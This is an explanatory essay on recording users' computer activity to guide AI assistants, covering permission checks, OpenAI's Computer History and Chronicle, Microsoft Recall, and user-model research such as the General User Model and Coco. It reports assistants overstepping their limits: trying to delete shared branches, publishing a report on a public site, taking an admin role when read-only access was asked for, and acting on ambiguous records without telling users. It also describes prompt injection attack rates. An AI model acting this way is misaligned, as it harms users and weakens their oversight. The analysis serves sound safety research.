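# Logging everything a user does to guide an AI assistant: safety benefits, privacy costs and misuse

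## Why an assistant might need a record of what its user does

An action log is a lasting, time-ordered record of what one person does on a device or service, such as clicks, typing, pages opened and messages sent. An AI assistant answers a person's requests and can also use software tools to act for them, such as by sending an email, moving money or deleting a file. Some researchers and companies now want the assistant to consult the log before acting and infer from it what the user would want. OpenAI's Computer History, for instance, records clicks, typing and app switches on a Mac if the user turns it on (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI launches Computer History in ChatGPT for macOS*). The dispute is over how much such a record improves safety, what it exposes, and whether a smaller record would work nearly as well.

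### From a request to an action

An assistant is built around a large language model, a program that reads and produces text. Developers give the model standing instructions, a store of information about the user and a set of tools it can call. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who asks an assistant to book a flight. The model picks a travel reservation tool, takes the dates from the request and the user's name and date of birth from the store, and may ask only for the card number. It then writes a call to the tool. Software outside the model runs the call and returns the result. The model then proposes another call, asks the user something or reports that the job is done.

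Mediation is a check made after an assistant proposes an action and before the action is executed. The check can allow the action, refuse it or refer it to the user. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) puts its safeguard at this point because a payment or a sent email may be impossible to undo.

A check needs something to compare the proposed action with, and the user's words often don't provide it. She and colleagues call a request underspecified when its words and the available context allow more than one course of action. In one of their examples, a user asks an assistant to "handle" some payment requests, and the assistant pays the overdue ones without being told to. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives cases adapted from the company's incident records for Claude Code, its programming assistant. A user asked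 it to "clean up old branches" (side copies of a software project), and it tried to delete copies on a shared server, though the user may have meant only the local ones. Another user said "cancel my job", and the assistant picked the running job with the most similar name.

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and an AI research assistant, and picked out the cases in which a researcher reworded a question after seeing the answer. In 176 of these 203 cases, the final wording contained information missing from the original, most often a limit on scope, such as a time period or place. We can't estimate from this how often people leave information out of requests in general, because the sample came from three people and included only reworded questions. Wen and colleagues got a more informative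 result when they removed details from benchmark questions. The assistants mostly carried on without noticing the gap, and when they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and continued.

The newest models are more careful, but only when they see a sign that a request is ambiguous. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested requests such as "cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" when two reservations fit the name (*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*). When the search displayed one reservation but gave a count of two, 23 of 36 earlier models acted in more than half of their runs, while Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra always opened the second record and then never acted. When the search returned only the first match, with no hint of another, those three models acted in 93% to 100% of runs.

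Zhao and colleagues show that better judgement can't fix this last case. If every search the assistant is allowed to run gives the same results whether one reservation fits the name or two do, no assistant can hold back more often when there are two than when there is one. To do that, it needs either an answer from the user or another source of information. An action log could be that source, but it helps only if the user's past actions bear on the question, for example if the user opened one of the two bookings yesterday.

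### Asking every time, and never asking

Wu and colleagues argue that neither of the ways phones ask for permission suits an AI assistant. Phones ask either when the user installs an app or when the app needs access to something. When an assistant is installed, nobody knows which data its future tasks will need. If it asks during a task instead, that task may need so many pieces of data that the questions defeat the purpose of having an assistant.

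People also stop reading the questions, a problem known as prompt fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one routine prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was making the case for its own automatic check, and the testers had no files of their own at stake, so real users may do somewhat better, but the decline over a session is harder to explain that way. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval, against 3% of individual permission requests, so the number of small questions seems to be a large part of the problem.

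Asking users what they mean has a similar limit. In software tasks, *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that results often levelled off or got worse as an assistant asked more questions, partly because the model had to read irrelevant or unusable answers. A model trained to choose its questions matched GPT-5's results with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

Some users instead grant blanket permission. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the permission checks off. The company gives two examples of what can go wrong even without an attacker. In one, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. In the other, Claude was asked to set up read-only access to billing and tried to use a role with full administrative control. An automatic check stopped both attempts.

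Attackers can also misdirect an assistant through prompt injection, which means planting text in a web page, file or message that the assistant mistakes for an instruction from its user. Success rates vary greatly between models. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, injections succeeded in 19.03% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, and in 0.09% on average against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks off. The traditional defence is least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the access its current task requires. Wu and colleagues observe that assistants tend to break this rule by design, because developers describe every tool and piece of data to the model so that it can use them.

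A user might ask an assistant to pay the usual supplier just after an email arrives saying that the supplier's bank details have changed. The request doesn't name the supplier or the account, and the email may be genuine or fraudulent.

### Log, memory and permission history

Three kinds of record could help an assistant with such a decision, though people often confuse them in public discussion. An action log would record every step of the flight booking: the user opened an airline's page at 9:14, typed a destination, compared four fares, chose an aisle seat and paid. A memory is stored text about a user that the assistant can load into later sessions, and it might hold one line, "prefers aisle seats". A permission history records only the user's past decisions to allow or refuse something. It might hold two entries, one allowing the travel tool to read the user's date of birth and one refusing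 it the passport number.

The most familiar record of this kind is an assistant's memory. *What We Risk When AI Systems Remember* (Ireri, 2025) describes how ChatGPT's memory grew from an editable list of "saved memories", which OpenAI introduced in February 2024, to a version in April 2025 that could draw on all of a user's past conversations. Even that version covers only what people type to the assistant. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) treats this as the central defect of current assistants, because they have access to almost nothing else a person does on a computer. The system it presents records the user's screen and uses the recordings to build a user model, which is a set of inferred statements about the person. The paper distinguishes screenshots, which are factual records, from inferences such as "this user is learning the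 guitar", which are guesses with confidence scores attached.

The idea of storing a person's records in a machine is much older than language models. Bush (1945), in *As We May Think*, imagined the memex, a desk-sized machine that would hold all of a person's books, records and letters and retrieve them quickly. In 2001 Microsoft Research began MyLifeBits, for which the computer scientist Gordon Bell digitised his papers and then collected web pages, phone calls and chats more or less automatically. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, followed in 2003 with LifeLog, a plan to capture everything from phone numbers dialled to "every breath taken". A DARPA spokeswoman told the reporter Jim Wolf that the work could lead to computers that build on a user's past and interpret his or her commands. Nearly the same argument is made for action logs today. The agency cancelled the project in February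 2004. In *LIFELOG DEAD* (2004), a campaigner from the Electronic Frontier Foundation called DARPA "gun-shy" after the outcry over an earlier data-mining programme. LifeLog's creator later said that the research had nothing to do with spying, according to WHYY's *Facebook, a computing pioneer, a secret government program, and a strange coincidence*.

### The case for a full log

Supporters of a full log can make four separate claims for it, and the evidence for them is uneven.

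The best-supported claim is that a log helps an assistant carry out vague requests. For *MemU-Bench*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) had people act out everyday phone use on a simulated Android device while software recorded screenshots and taps. They then gave assistants 118 vague tasks, such as phoning the repairman a friend had mentioned. The detail missing from each task was somewhere in hundreds of steps of history. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 23.7% of the tasks without the history and 73.7% with an organised digest of it. *PersonalAlign* (2026) also supports the claim. In its tests, assistants could often tell what kind of operation a vague instruction called for, but failed on the details because they lacked information about the user's preferences.

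That is a large effect, but the comparison slightly overstates the log's benefit, because Liu and colleagues planted the missing detail in the histories. In ordinary life, that detail may never have appeared on the screen. Letting the assistant ask for a rough hint also helped. With the open model Qwen3.5-397B, it raised success from 13.6% to 39.0%, compared with 52.5% with the digest, so the log's advantage over asking is much smaller than its advantage over having neither. The benchmark also measures only whether the assistant finished the task, not whether the user would have agreed to each step, which is the safety question.

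A log may also show what the user tends to allow. Someone who has paid the same invoice every month for two years will probably not object to paying it again, and Wu and colleagues found people's decisions about sharing data consistent enough within a given context to be worth predicting. But inferring consent from habit can go wrong. When Anthropic looked at dangerous actions that its automatic check had let through, the check had usually detected the danger but was wrong about whether the user had permitted the action. For example, the user had approved something similar earlier, and the check treated this as approval of the new action. A complete log would contain far more approvals of similar actions than a single session does.

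The third claim concerns provenance, the record of who or what caused an action or supplied a piece of data. Database and security engineers have long used such records to trace a result back to its inputs. She and colleagues apply the idea to assistants, requiring each part of a proposed action to trace back to the user's request, the tool's documentation or the results of earlier steps. An account number whose only source is this morning's email would then stand out. This mainly requires a record of what the assistant read and did. The user's own history can help a little, for example by showing the account number the user typed in for last year's payments, but provenance doesn't seem to require recording every click.

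Much the same applies to the last claim, that a log lets people reconstruct what went wrong. They do need a record, because assistants don't reliably report their own doubts. Zhao and colleagues ran a version of their test in which the action could be undone, so an assistant might reasonably go ahead and then mention the second match. Of the 12 earlier models that went ahead despite a count of two, 11 told the user in at most half of those runs. An independent record would supply the missing information. It would have to cover everything the assistant did, but only the instructions and approvals the user gave.

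### The case against

The same file is a surveillance record, whatever its purpose. Privacy International's *Your future AI Assistant still needs to earn your trust* argues that combining data from many sources reveals more than the sources do separately. A music service may have a record that someone is playing a list called "depressing songs"; an assistant could combine that with the person's latest messages, and who sent them, to infer a mood and a reason for it. The file also covers people who never agreed to be in it. When ChatGPT became able to search a Mac user's text messages, security experts worried most about the people the user had texted with, as Sataua (2026) reported in *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts*.

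A log of everything a user does is also a target for thieves, because it gathers in one place data that was spread across separate apps. Critics raised this objection to Microsoft's Recall, which takes screenshots every few seconds, as soon as the company announced it in 2024.

The inferences can also be wrong. Shaikh and colleagues describe a system that infers from a wedding invitation that the user needs to buy or rent a suit. They give that guess a confidence of only 0.4, because the need isn't stated on the screen. A wrong guess like this does little harm if the assistant only suggests a suit, but more if it has already paid for one.

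The objection is stronger if one accepts contextual integrity, the privacy principle that information should flow only in ways that fit the setting in which someone shared it. Ireri points out that our doctor, our employer and our friends each know a different part of us, and hardly anyone knows us across a whole life, which limits the influence any one of them can have. A full log removes that separation. To address this problem, Shaikh and colleagues include a filter that tries to discard whatever the user would not expect the system to record.

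Data minimisation is the principle of collecting and keeping no more personal data than a stated purpose needs. A full log is hard to reconcile with this principle, because much of the log's value lies in details whose use nobody can state in advance. Liu and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with some of their assistants, which kept only a running summary of the user's activity. The assistants wrote this summary before any request arrived, and it often left out the detail that the request needed.

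## What current products record and where they keep it

Computer History is the clearest current example of a large company building a record specifically for an assistant. It records a person's work across apps and websites on a Mac and gives the results to ChatGPT and to Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, both of which can also operate the computer. The app deletes the detailed record within about two days and keeps only written summaries, which are closer to a memory than to an action log.

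OpenAI released the feature on 13 August 2026 for Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), it helps users continue their work without re-explaining every detail. Kaspersky's *Dear diary* gives an example of a request it should make possible: "send a reminder to whoever I was emailing about last week's deliveries".

### Turning it on

Computer History is off by default. To turn it on, a Pro subscriber opens the Integrations page in the app's settings and reads a set of warnings. ChatGPT's Memories setting must also be on. The user then chooses which apps and websites to include and approves several macOS permission requests.

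At work, an administrator has to grant access before employees can use the feature. Tarre reports that Enterprise administrators can limit access to selected roles, and that granting it doesn't start any recording. Each employee still has to opt in.

The opening notice also asks the user to agree to pause recording during audio and video calls. MacStories' *Hands-On with Computer History* welcomed the reminder but doubted that many people would follow it, even though pausing takes one click in the menu bar. OpenAI similarly advises users to turn the feature off when using messaging apps unless the other people have expressly agreed. Because the user must pause recording, other people's consent depends on the user remembering to ask for it.

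OpenAI left the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom out of the launch of Computer History, but opened it to Pro users there a week later, on 20 August. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* (2026) release notes announce the same change for Business users. Several press reports from launch week, including The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT feature logs your keystrokes*, still give the impression that Europeans can't use the feature.

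### What the app captures

Computer History gets its information through the Mac's accessibility functions, which exist mainly for people who can't use a screen or mouse in the usual way. Apps expose their text and button names to other programs so that a screen reader, for example, can speak the contents of a window aloud to a blind user. Computer History reads the same information.

Although the app takes no screenshots, it can collect much of the text on the screen. Kaspersky's list includes window titles, blocks of text, image captions in the browser, the names of the things a user clicks on, and text as the user types it into a field. If someone watches a video, the app can't capture the picture, but it can collect the title, site name and description. If someone looks through photos, it gets the file and folder names. It usually gets only the title of the meeting window from a video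 call. But if the user has live captions on, the app can collect those too, so it can record what people say even though it never records sound.

The app never records private browsing windows, password fields that show dots instead of letters, the microphone or the computer's own audio. The user controls what else it records by listing either the apps and sites to exclude or the only ones to include.

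With an exclusion list, the app records anything the user didn't think to exclude, including newly installed programs. Vaughan (2026), in *Computer History*, recommends an inclusion list because other programs on the Mac can read the unencrypted summaries, and a short list of trusted apps limits what they could find there. The MacStories reviewer started by excluding only three password managers, as many careful people probably would. One of the first summaries then named a colleague the reviewer had just exchanged messages with.

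Accounts differ on whether the app keeps the exact words a person types. Vaughan writes that it summarises typing "structurally, not verbatim", while Kaspersky says it captures the typed text itself. They may be describing different stages, since the raw events could contain the text while the finished summaries leave most of it out. If the raw events do contain typed text, they could also include words that the user deleted before sending a message.

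### From events to summaries

The ChatGPT app first writes the events to temporary files on the Mac, in a folder that only ChatGPT and apps the user has permitted can open. From time to time, the app starts a hidden Codex session and sends recent events to OpenAI's servers, where a model summarizes them. The app saves the summary on the Mac as a plain text file. Tarre reports that OpenAI says it doesn't keep the event files after this processing, unless the law requires it, and doesn't train its models on them.

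The temporary files stay on the Mac for up to 48 hours. Kaspersky says the app deletes the events once it has a summary of them, while MacStories says it deletes them after 48 hours. MacStories found a new summary every ten minutes, and OpenAI's servers write the summaries, so events must leave the Mac about that often while someone is working, well before the 48-hour limit.

The summaries are quite detailed. The one MacStories examined covered ten minutes and ran to just under 700 words. It opened with a title, a description and a list of apps, then described how the reviewer had edited an article, consulted OpenAI's documentation, messaged a colleague, checked some settings and queued a screenshot for upload. It noted that the upload hadn't finished by the end of the period. It also included a guess that the visit to the settings was "likely related" to the article.

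Vaughan gives a much shorter sample and describes its level of detail as coarse by design. Its three sentences cover editing one file, running tests and opening a web page. The MacStories file is better evidence of the level of detail because it came from the reviewer's own morning of work. Vaughan's sample may only illustrate the format.

When the user later asks a question, ChatGPT loads the relevant summaries into the conversation. If a summary mentions a document or a Slack conversation, ChatGPT can also find the original and read that instead. In the MacStories test, the reviewer asked Codex to send a draft to a colleague, and Codex found the right file and put it in the right message thread. Apple's new Siri, given the same request, pasted the whole text into the message with stray formatting codes. This was a single attempt, made within hours of installing the feature, but a log seems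 most useful for vague requests like this.

OpenAI describes Computer History as a way to find earlier work, summarise a day and spot repeated tasks, not as a check on proposed actions. It handles permission separately. For instance, OpenAI says that when ChatGPT sends a text through its Apple Messages plugin, it asks the user by default to approve the message and the recipients. Computer History is therefore mostly based on the claim that a log helps with vague requests, and it doesn't yet test whether a log can replace the user's approval.

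When the feature detects a repeated task, it may suggest a "skill", a reusable set of instructions that lets the assistant do the task itself. This comes closer to acting on past behaviour, but the user still has to ask for the skill, so repeating a task doesn't count as permission to automate it.

### What stays, and what the user can delete

The summaries stay on the Mac until the user deletes them, so they may last for years. Computer History keeps them unencrypted in an open folder, where any program running under the same user account may be able to read or steal them. The raw events, which last two days at most, are in a protected folder. Kaspersky, which sells security software for Macs, advises users to turn on the Mac's disk encryption. That helps if someone steals a laptop that is switched off, but not against a malicious program running while the user is logged in.

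OpenAI may also keep a lasting copy of some of this material, because once ChatGPT has used a summary in a conversation, OpenAI stores that content under the same rules as any other chat. Tarre adds that the conversation may include interaction events as well as summaries. OpenAI may train its models on the chat if the user's settings allow, so whether any of the material can end up in training depends partly on whether the user asks a question that draws on it. Deleting the file on the Mac presumably doesn't remove the copy in the chat, since the two are stored separately under different rules.

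The app displays the local files as a timeline, and the user can delete a single entry or clear the last ten minutes, the last hour, the last day or everything. Because the files are ordinary text, the user can also open and search them without ChatGPT. The feature has no automatic expiry, but Vaughan suggests a one-line command that would provide it by deleting every file more than seven days old.

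If the app produces a summary every ten minutes, OpenAI's servers have already processed an embarrassing entry by the time the user sees it in the timeline. To keep something from leaving the Mac, the user has to pause the recording or exclude the relevant app beforehand.

Pauses and exclusions also leave gaps in the record. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* says that ChatGPT can draw only on the activity it captured, "not everything you have ever done on your computer". An assistant that found no record of a payment to a supplier couldn't conclude that the user had never made one, because the user may have followed OpenAI's advice and excluded the bank's website.

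### How much a working year adds up to

Two hours of normal computer use produced about 3,500 events, according to tests that Kaspersky attributes to digital forensics researchers. Kaspersky links to a post on X by an account called r3nzsec, not to a published study, so the figure is a rough guide at best. The number of events also depends on the work, since someone reading a long contract will click and type much less than someone answering customer emails.

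If the rate held steady, it would come to 1,750 events an hour:

- 14,000 in an eight-hour day
- 3.5 million in a working year of 250 days

That is about 29 events a minute. A person typing at a modest 40 words a minute presses about 200 keys a minute, so unless the testers typed very little, the app probably groups multiple keystrokes into one event.

Because of the 48-hour limit, Computer History would have at most about 28,000 events on the Mac at once, from two full working days, rather than 3.5 million. The summaries, however, accumulate. At one every ten minutes, an eight-hour day produces 48 and a working year produces 12,000. If they were all as long as the one MacStories examined, they would total about 8.4 million words a year, as much as 84 novels of 100,000 words each. The true figure is probably lower, since people take breaks and some ten-minute periods contain little worth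 describing. But even a tenth of those 8.4 million words would be far more than a person would read to check for mistakes.

But the summaries leave out a great deal, since on these figures each one replaces about 290 events. In the earlier example, a supplier's bank details seem to have changed. If the user typed the old account number in March, the event that recorded it was gone two days later. The number survives only if the model happened to include it in the summary, months before anyone knew it would matter. Liu and colleagues found that running summaries often failed in this way. The summary might still help indirectly, by pointing the assistant to the old invoice or the bank's website, where it could look up the number.

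A longer-lasting action log would avoid this problem, but only by keeping millions of events, many of them containing other people's words.

### Recording the screen instead

OpenAI's first attempt was Chronicle, a research preview added to Codex in April 2026. It took screenshots at intervals and sent them to OpenAI's servers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Codex for Mac now watches your screen to build context*. OpenAI's *Chronicle* adds that a temporary Codex session could process selected screenshots, text extracted from them, the times, and the locations of files on the Mac. The session produced unencrypted text files much like those of Computer History. OpenAI said that it didn't keep the screenshots on its servers afterwards, with the same exception for legal requirements.

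On the Mac, Chronicle deleted screenshots once they were more than six hours old, but OpenAI specified that this happened "while Chronicle is running". It is unclear from this wording how long the last screenshots remained if the user quit the program.

OpenAI replaced Chronicle with Computer History, which captures less but handles the data in much the same way. Computer History doesn't need permission to record the screen, and it offers finer control over apps and websites. But the data still goes to OpenAI's servers, the lasting files are still unencrypted, and OpenAI still warns of prompt injection. The raw data now stays on the Mac for up to 48 hours instead of six. The Register, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Ditches Recall-Style Screenshot Surveillance For Friendly Keylogging*, said the company had swapped one kind of surveillance for another. That is a little unfair, because the events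 it records leave out photographs, video and anything else that an app doesn't expose as text. But text is easier to search than pictures, and a log of typing can catch things that occasional screenshots would miss.

Kaspersky attributes the change to the bad publicity around Microsoft's Recall, but that can't be the whole explanation, since OpenAI launched Chronicle almost two years after the outcry over Recall began. Cost probably mattered too. Chronicle quickly used up subscribers' usage limits, and OpenAI says Computer History needs fewer tokens, the units of text AI companies use to measure usage.

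Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024 for its new Windows computers, called Copilot+ PCs. Recall would take screenshots so that the user could search what had appeared on the screen. Microsoft stressed that the data would stay on the machine, and planned to turn the feature on by default. Security researchers then found that Recall stored the text from the screenshots in an ordinary database file, which other programs running under the user's account could read. One researcher, Alexander Hagenah, published a tool that extracted the data. In June, Microsoft made the feature opt-in and postponed the release.

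The version of Recall that Microsoft described in September 2024 encrypts both the screenshots and the text. Windows decrypts them only in an isolated part of memory, after the user has signed in with a face, a fingerprint or a PIN. Recall also tries to filter out passwords and card numbers, and users can exclude apps and websites or remove the feature completely. Microsoft gave it to volunteer testers in November 2024 and released it generally on Copilot+ PCs in April 2025. Its reputation hasn't recovered, and when Computer History appeared in August 2026, Windows Central's *ChatGPT adds Windows 11's most hated feature to Mac* compared it with Recall.

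The redesigned Recall stores its data more safely, though. Researchers found that its first version kept data in a readable file that other programs could open, and OpenAI accepts much the same weakness in Computer History. Recall also processes its data on the user's own computer. But it captures far more, because a screenshot includes everything visible in a window, and it keeps the screenshots. One advantage of plain text files is that users can easily check and edit what the assistant will read. Encryption wouldn't have to remove that advantage, since an app can display encrypted records to their owner.

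Recall is mainly a search tool for the user, whereas Computer History gives information to an assistant that can act. A wrong entry in Computer History could therefore lead the assistant to send a file to the wrong person, which is more serious than the few seconds lost to a wrong result in Recall.

Screenpipe, an open-source program, records the screen and sound on the user's computer and stores the data there. It extracts the text and lets other AI programs search it. Its developers market it as a source of context for agents, which are assistants that carry out tasks with some independence. If the assistant runs on a company's servers, however, whatever it retrieves from Screenpipe is sent from the user's computer to those servers.

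| Product | What it captures | Where processing happens | What it keeps | Default and controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer History (August 2026) | Clicks, typing, app switches and text that apps expose | OpenAI's servers | Raw events for up to 48 hours; unencrypted summaries until the user deletes them | Off; include or exclude apps and sites, pause, delete |
| Chronicle (April 2026, since replaced) | Screenshots | OpenAI's servers | Screenshots for about six hours while running; unencrypted summaries | Off; pause, edit or delete files |
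| Recall (redesigned version) | Screenshots and the text in them | The user's computer | Encrypted screenshots and text | Off; exclude apps and sites, delete, uninstall |
| Screenpipe | Screen and sound | The user's computer, plus any outside AI service the user connects | Recordings and searchable text on the user's disk | Records only if the user installs and runs it |

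## How a log is turned into beliefs about the user

An assistant can't read millions of events before each action, and few of them state a preference, so a program first has to turn them into a user model. The best-documented program of this kind is the General User Model, the screen-recording system from Shaikh and colleagues.

### From a screenshot to a statement

The system takes a screenshot when the user clicks or types. A vision-language model, which can read images as well as text, describes what is on the screen and what the user did across up to ten screenshots. After the privacy filter runs, a second model, Llama 3.3, turns the description into statements about the user. Llama works from the description, not the screenshots, so any mistake in the description carries over into the statements.

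One of the paper's examples starts with screenshots of its lead author switching between YouTube and Overleaf, an online editor for scientific papers. Llama first writes an explanation that the user "appears distracted" and is moving between an ice cream recipe video and occasional typing. From this it derives a statement, "User periodically views ice cream recipes while writing." It then scores the statement from 1 to 10 for confidence and for decay, which is how fast the statement will go out of date. The model is instructed to be conservative about confidence, since a person may only have glanced at what was on the screen.

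The ice cream statement gets a confidence of 6. The system then runs a keyword search for older statements on the same subject, favouring recent ones and ones that differ from each other. Llama labels each result as identical, similar or unrelated to the ice cream statement. "User might have a sweet tooth" would count as similar, and "User is a CS Ph.D. student" as unrelated.

When the system finds a similar statement, it revises. Suppose a later observation produces "User messaged ice cream recipes to colleague during a meeting", also with a confidence of 6. Given both statements, Llama writes "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes" and raises the confidence to 10. That seems to me too strong a conclusion from two sightings that each scored only 6, and there was no mention of distraction in either earlier statement. Revision can also lower a score when new evidence contradicts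 an old statement. A statement that falls to zero stays in the store, but ordinary searches no longer return it.

The decay score is meant to make statements rank lower in searches as they age. The system multiplies a statement's search score by e^(−2 × decay × age in days), but the paper is inconsistent about whether high or low decay scores mean slow decay. It gives "is a Ph.D. student" a decay score of 1.0 and describes that as slow. Under the formula, that statement would keep 14% of its search score after one day, while a statement about a passing bout of debugging, with a decay score of 0.6, would keep 30%. If low scores mean slow decay instead, and the scale starts at 0.1, even the slowest-decaying statement would keep only 0.25% of its search score after 30 days. To find evidence about a yearly bill, an assistant would have to search without decay, which the software allows.

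Shaikh and colleagues also built Gumbo, an assistant that uses the statements to offer help. It suggested suit rentals in Chicago after combining three statements: the user was probably going to a wedding there (0.8), owned no suitable clothes (0.6) and needed to budget (0.5). If those scores were accurate probabilities and the statements were independent, the chance that all three were true would be 24%.

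A suggestion can still be worth making at those odds. Gumbo compares the expected value of interrupting with that of staying silent, which means it should interrupt if the chance that the user will value the suggestion is greater than C / (B + M + C). Here B is the benefit of the help, M is the harm of not offering it when the user needs it, and C is the harm of an unwanted interruption. If B is 8 and M and C are both 4, the threshold is 25%. Llama estimates all of these numbers.

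In this rule, C covers only how disruptive an unwanted suggestion would be. That is reasonable for Gumbo, which may search for a rental shop but is designed to stop before doing anything irreversible, such as ordering the suit. An assistant that used the same rule for payments would have to include in C the money it might lose, and a 25% chance of being right would then rarely be enough to justify acting.

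### How often the statements were right

In the first test, 18 people each gave the system the last 200 messages from their main Gmail inbox and judged ten of the resulting statements. They rated 76.15% of the 180 statements as accurate, including all of those with the top confidence score. Accuracy was 73.28% in a version without the search for older statements and 74.41% in one without search or revision. The differences weren't significant, so most of the accuracy seems to come from the language model's first guess. But participants preferred the full system's statements when they compared the versions directly.

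The full system's confidence scores were also better. Shaikh and colleagues measured them with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower is better, and giving every statement a confidence of 50% would score 0.25. The full system scored 0.17, compared with 0.36 without search. However, giving every statement a confidence of 76%, the full system's overall accuracy, would have scored 0.18, so the individual confidence scores added little information beyond that average.

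The second test used data closer to a real action log. Five people let the system record their screens for five days, with Gumbo making suggestions on the last four. They rated 79% of a sample of the system's statements about them as accurate, but the Brier score was 0.28, worse than giving every statement a 50% chance of being true. Most of this error came from giving true statements low confidence scores. Shaikh and colleagues prefer this to overconfidence, though an assistant that asks when it is unsure would ask some unnecessary questions.

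These samples are enough to show that a model can infer many true things from an inbox or a few days of screen recordings, but not to establish an error rate for people in general. Most of the 18 came from an academic institution, and their median age was 26. The five were acquaintances of the researchers, or acquaintances of acquaintances, and the university's ethics board had capped their number at five. Statements about one person also tend to be right or wrong together, so 180 judgements from 18 people are weaker evidence than 180 judgements from 180 people would be.

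Small samples are even weaker evidence about rare errors, which matter most if an assistant is going to act. The perfect result at top confidence matters most for safety, since an assistant might act without asking only at that level of confidence. But if each participant had judged one such statement, 18 correct answers out of 18 would still be compatible with a true error rate of about 15%. Shaikh and colleagues report that a few statements were confident and wrong. One participant found a fairly high-confidence statement based on a phishing email, which the system had taken as a sign of the participant's own interests.

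Many of the correct statements were also easy to get right, such as that a participant works for a particular company or is annoyed by notifications from a website. One person compared the results favourably with zodiac signs, but that may be a reason for caution, since people readily agree with vague descriptions of themselves. Even when true, statements this obvious or vague wouldn't help an assistant decide whether to pay an invoice.

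### Predicting the next action

Another way to test a user model is to check whether the user later does what it predicts. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues, 2026), a study with the same lead author, did this with a system called LongNAP. The data were screenshots from 20 people's phones, recorded over four weeks in March and April 2021. They covered 1,837 hours of screen time, and a model turned them into 359,219 short descriptions of actions.

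LongNAP takes a person's last 16 actions and predicts the next eight. It first writes a guess about what the person is doing and uses that guess to search its notes on the same person's past. It then revises the guess using what it finds and predicts the actions. During training, it makes four attempts at each prediction, and another model scores each attempt from 0 to 1 by comparing it with what the person did. LongNAP learns from those scores and saves the reasoning from the best attempt as a new note.

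The researchers trained a separate copy of LongNAP for each person on the first two weeks of data and tested it on the fourth week. The average score was 0.38, compared with 0.27 for the best alternative, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash with examples from the person's history. On a single attempt, 17.1% of the predicted sequences scored at least 0.5, the threshold for being well aligned with what the person did. In the 10% of cases where LongNAP was most confident, 25.9% reached that threshold.

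This is impressive given how many things a person might do next, but "well aligned" is a loose standard. One prediction scored 0.6 because the user opened a page of experiment results as predicted, even though they then clicked on a different chart and switched to another program. A prediction about a payment could meet the same standard with the wrong account number. Each action covers about 15 seconds, so the whole prediction covers only about two minutes.

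Average scores also varied by person, from 0.30 to 0.46. One of the two people with the highest averages used their phone almost entirely to fill in online surveys, and Gemini already scored 0.42 for that person without any special training. A log is probably most useful for predicting routines, but users may need those predictions least.

The correct answers are also somewhat doubtful, because a model wrote the descriptions of what people did. Shaikh and colleagues checked the method on computer recordings that two of them had labelled by hand. The model's descriptions scored 0.70 for similarity when it had screenshots, clicks and keystrokes, but 0.60 when it had only screenshots, as in the phone data. However, LongNAP runs on a small model from 2025 and was still improving when the researchers ran out of budget, so a system built today could well do better.

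Shaikh and colleagues also released SleepWalk, a simple assistant that carries out the actions LongNAP predicts. The scores above don't measure whether people would want that. The researchers point out that someone who habitually procrastinates may not want a model that helps them procrastinate.

### Learning when to offer help

Coco, a desktop assistant from NVIDIA and its collaborators, also uses people's reactions. *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes a part of Coco that runs on the user's own machine and reviews recent screenshots every few seconds. It writes down what the user is doing and probably wants, then decides whether to offer help. It builds up longer-term statements about the user with the General User Model's method.

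Coco treats its decision to make an offer as correct if the user accepts and as a mistake if the user dismisses or ignores the offer. Those two signals alone could teach it to stay silent, so it also looks for missed chances to help, such as when a user repeats the same operation or asks an AI tool for help. The model then writes a corrected version of each wrong decision and turns the corrections into rules, which it adds to its own instructions.

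One of the researchers examined the rules Coco had learned from a week of their own use. By the second day, Coco had learned that a visible "TODO" often meant a chance to help. By the fifth, it offered help when the researcher was filling in a TODO, but not when they were scrolling through a document to review it.

Ten people used Coco for a week. The researchers measured its timing with F1, which combines precision (the share of Coco's offers that the user welcomed) and recall (the share of the user's needs that Coco noticed). F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only if both are high. Suppose Coco makes ten offers and the user welcomes four. Precision is then 0.4. If the user also asks for help four times when Coco hadn't offered any, Coco noticed four of eight needs, so recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.44. The paper's "macro" F1 is the average of the individual users'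 scores, so heavy and light users count equally.

Macro F1 rose from 0.199 to 0.515 over the week. On the first day, six of the ten people scored zero because Coco had made no suggestion they found helpful. If 0.199 is the first-day average, as it appears to be, the other four already averaged about 0.50. Much of the rise may therefore have come from Coco starting to make helpful suggestions to those six, and less from improving its timing.

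The paper describes no comparison group using a version of Coco that didn't learn, so we can't tell Coco's learning apart from its users' learning. Users may have found out what Coco was good for and changed what they asked. Shao and colleagues also note that they probably undercounted missed needs, because someone can want help without asking for it. Coco counts an ignored offer as a rejection, although the user may be busy.

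In a separate test on simulated users, with the same model that ran in the user study, learning raised macro F1 from 0.19 to 0.48 but also raised the false-alarm rate from 4.7% to 24.9%. That may be an acceptable trade-off when each false alarm is a small pop-up that the user can close, but the same shift towards acting would be dangerous in an assistant that deletes files.

### What people do and what they would endorse

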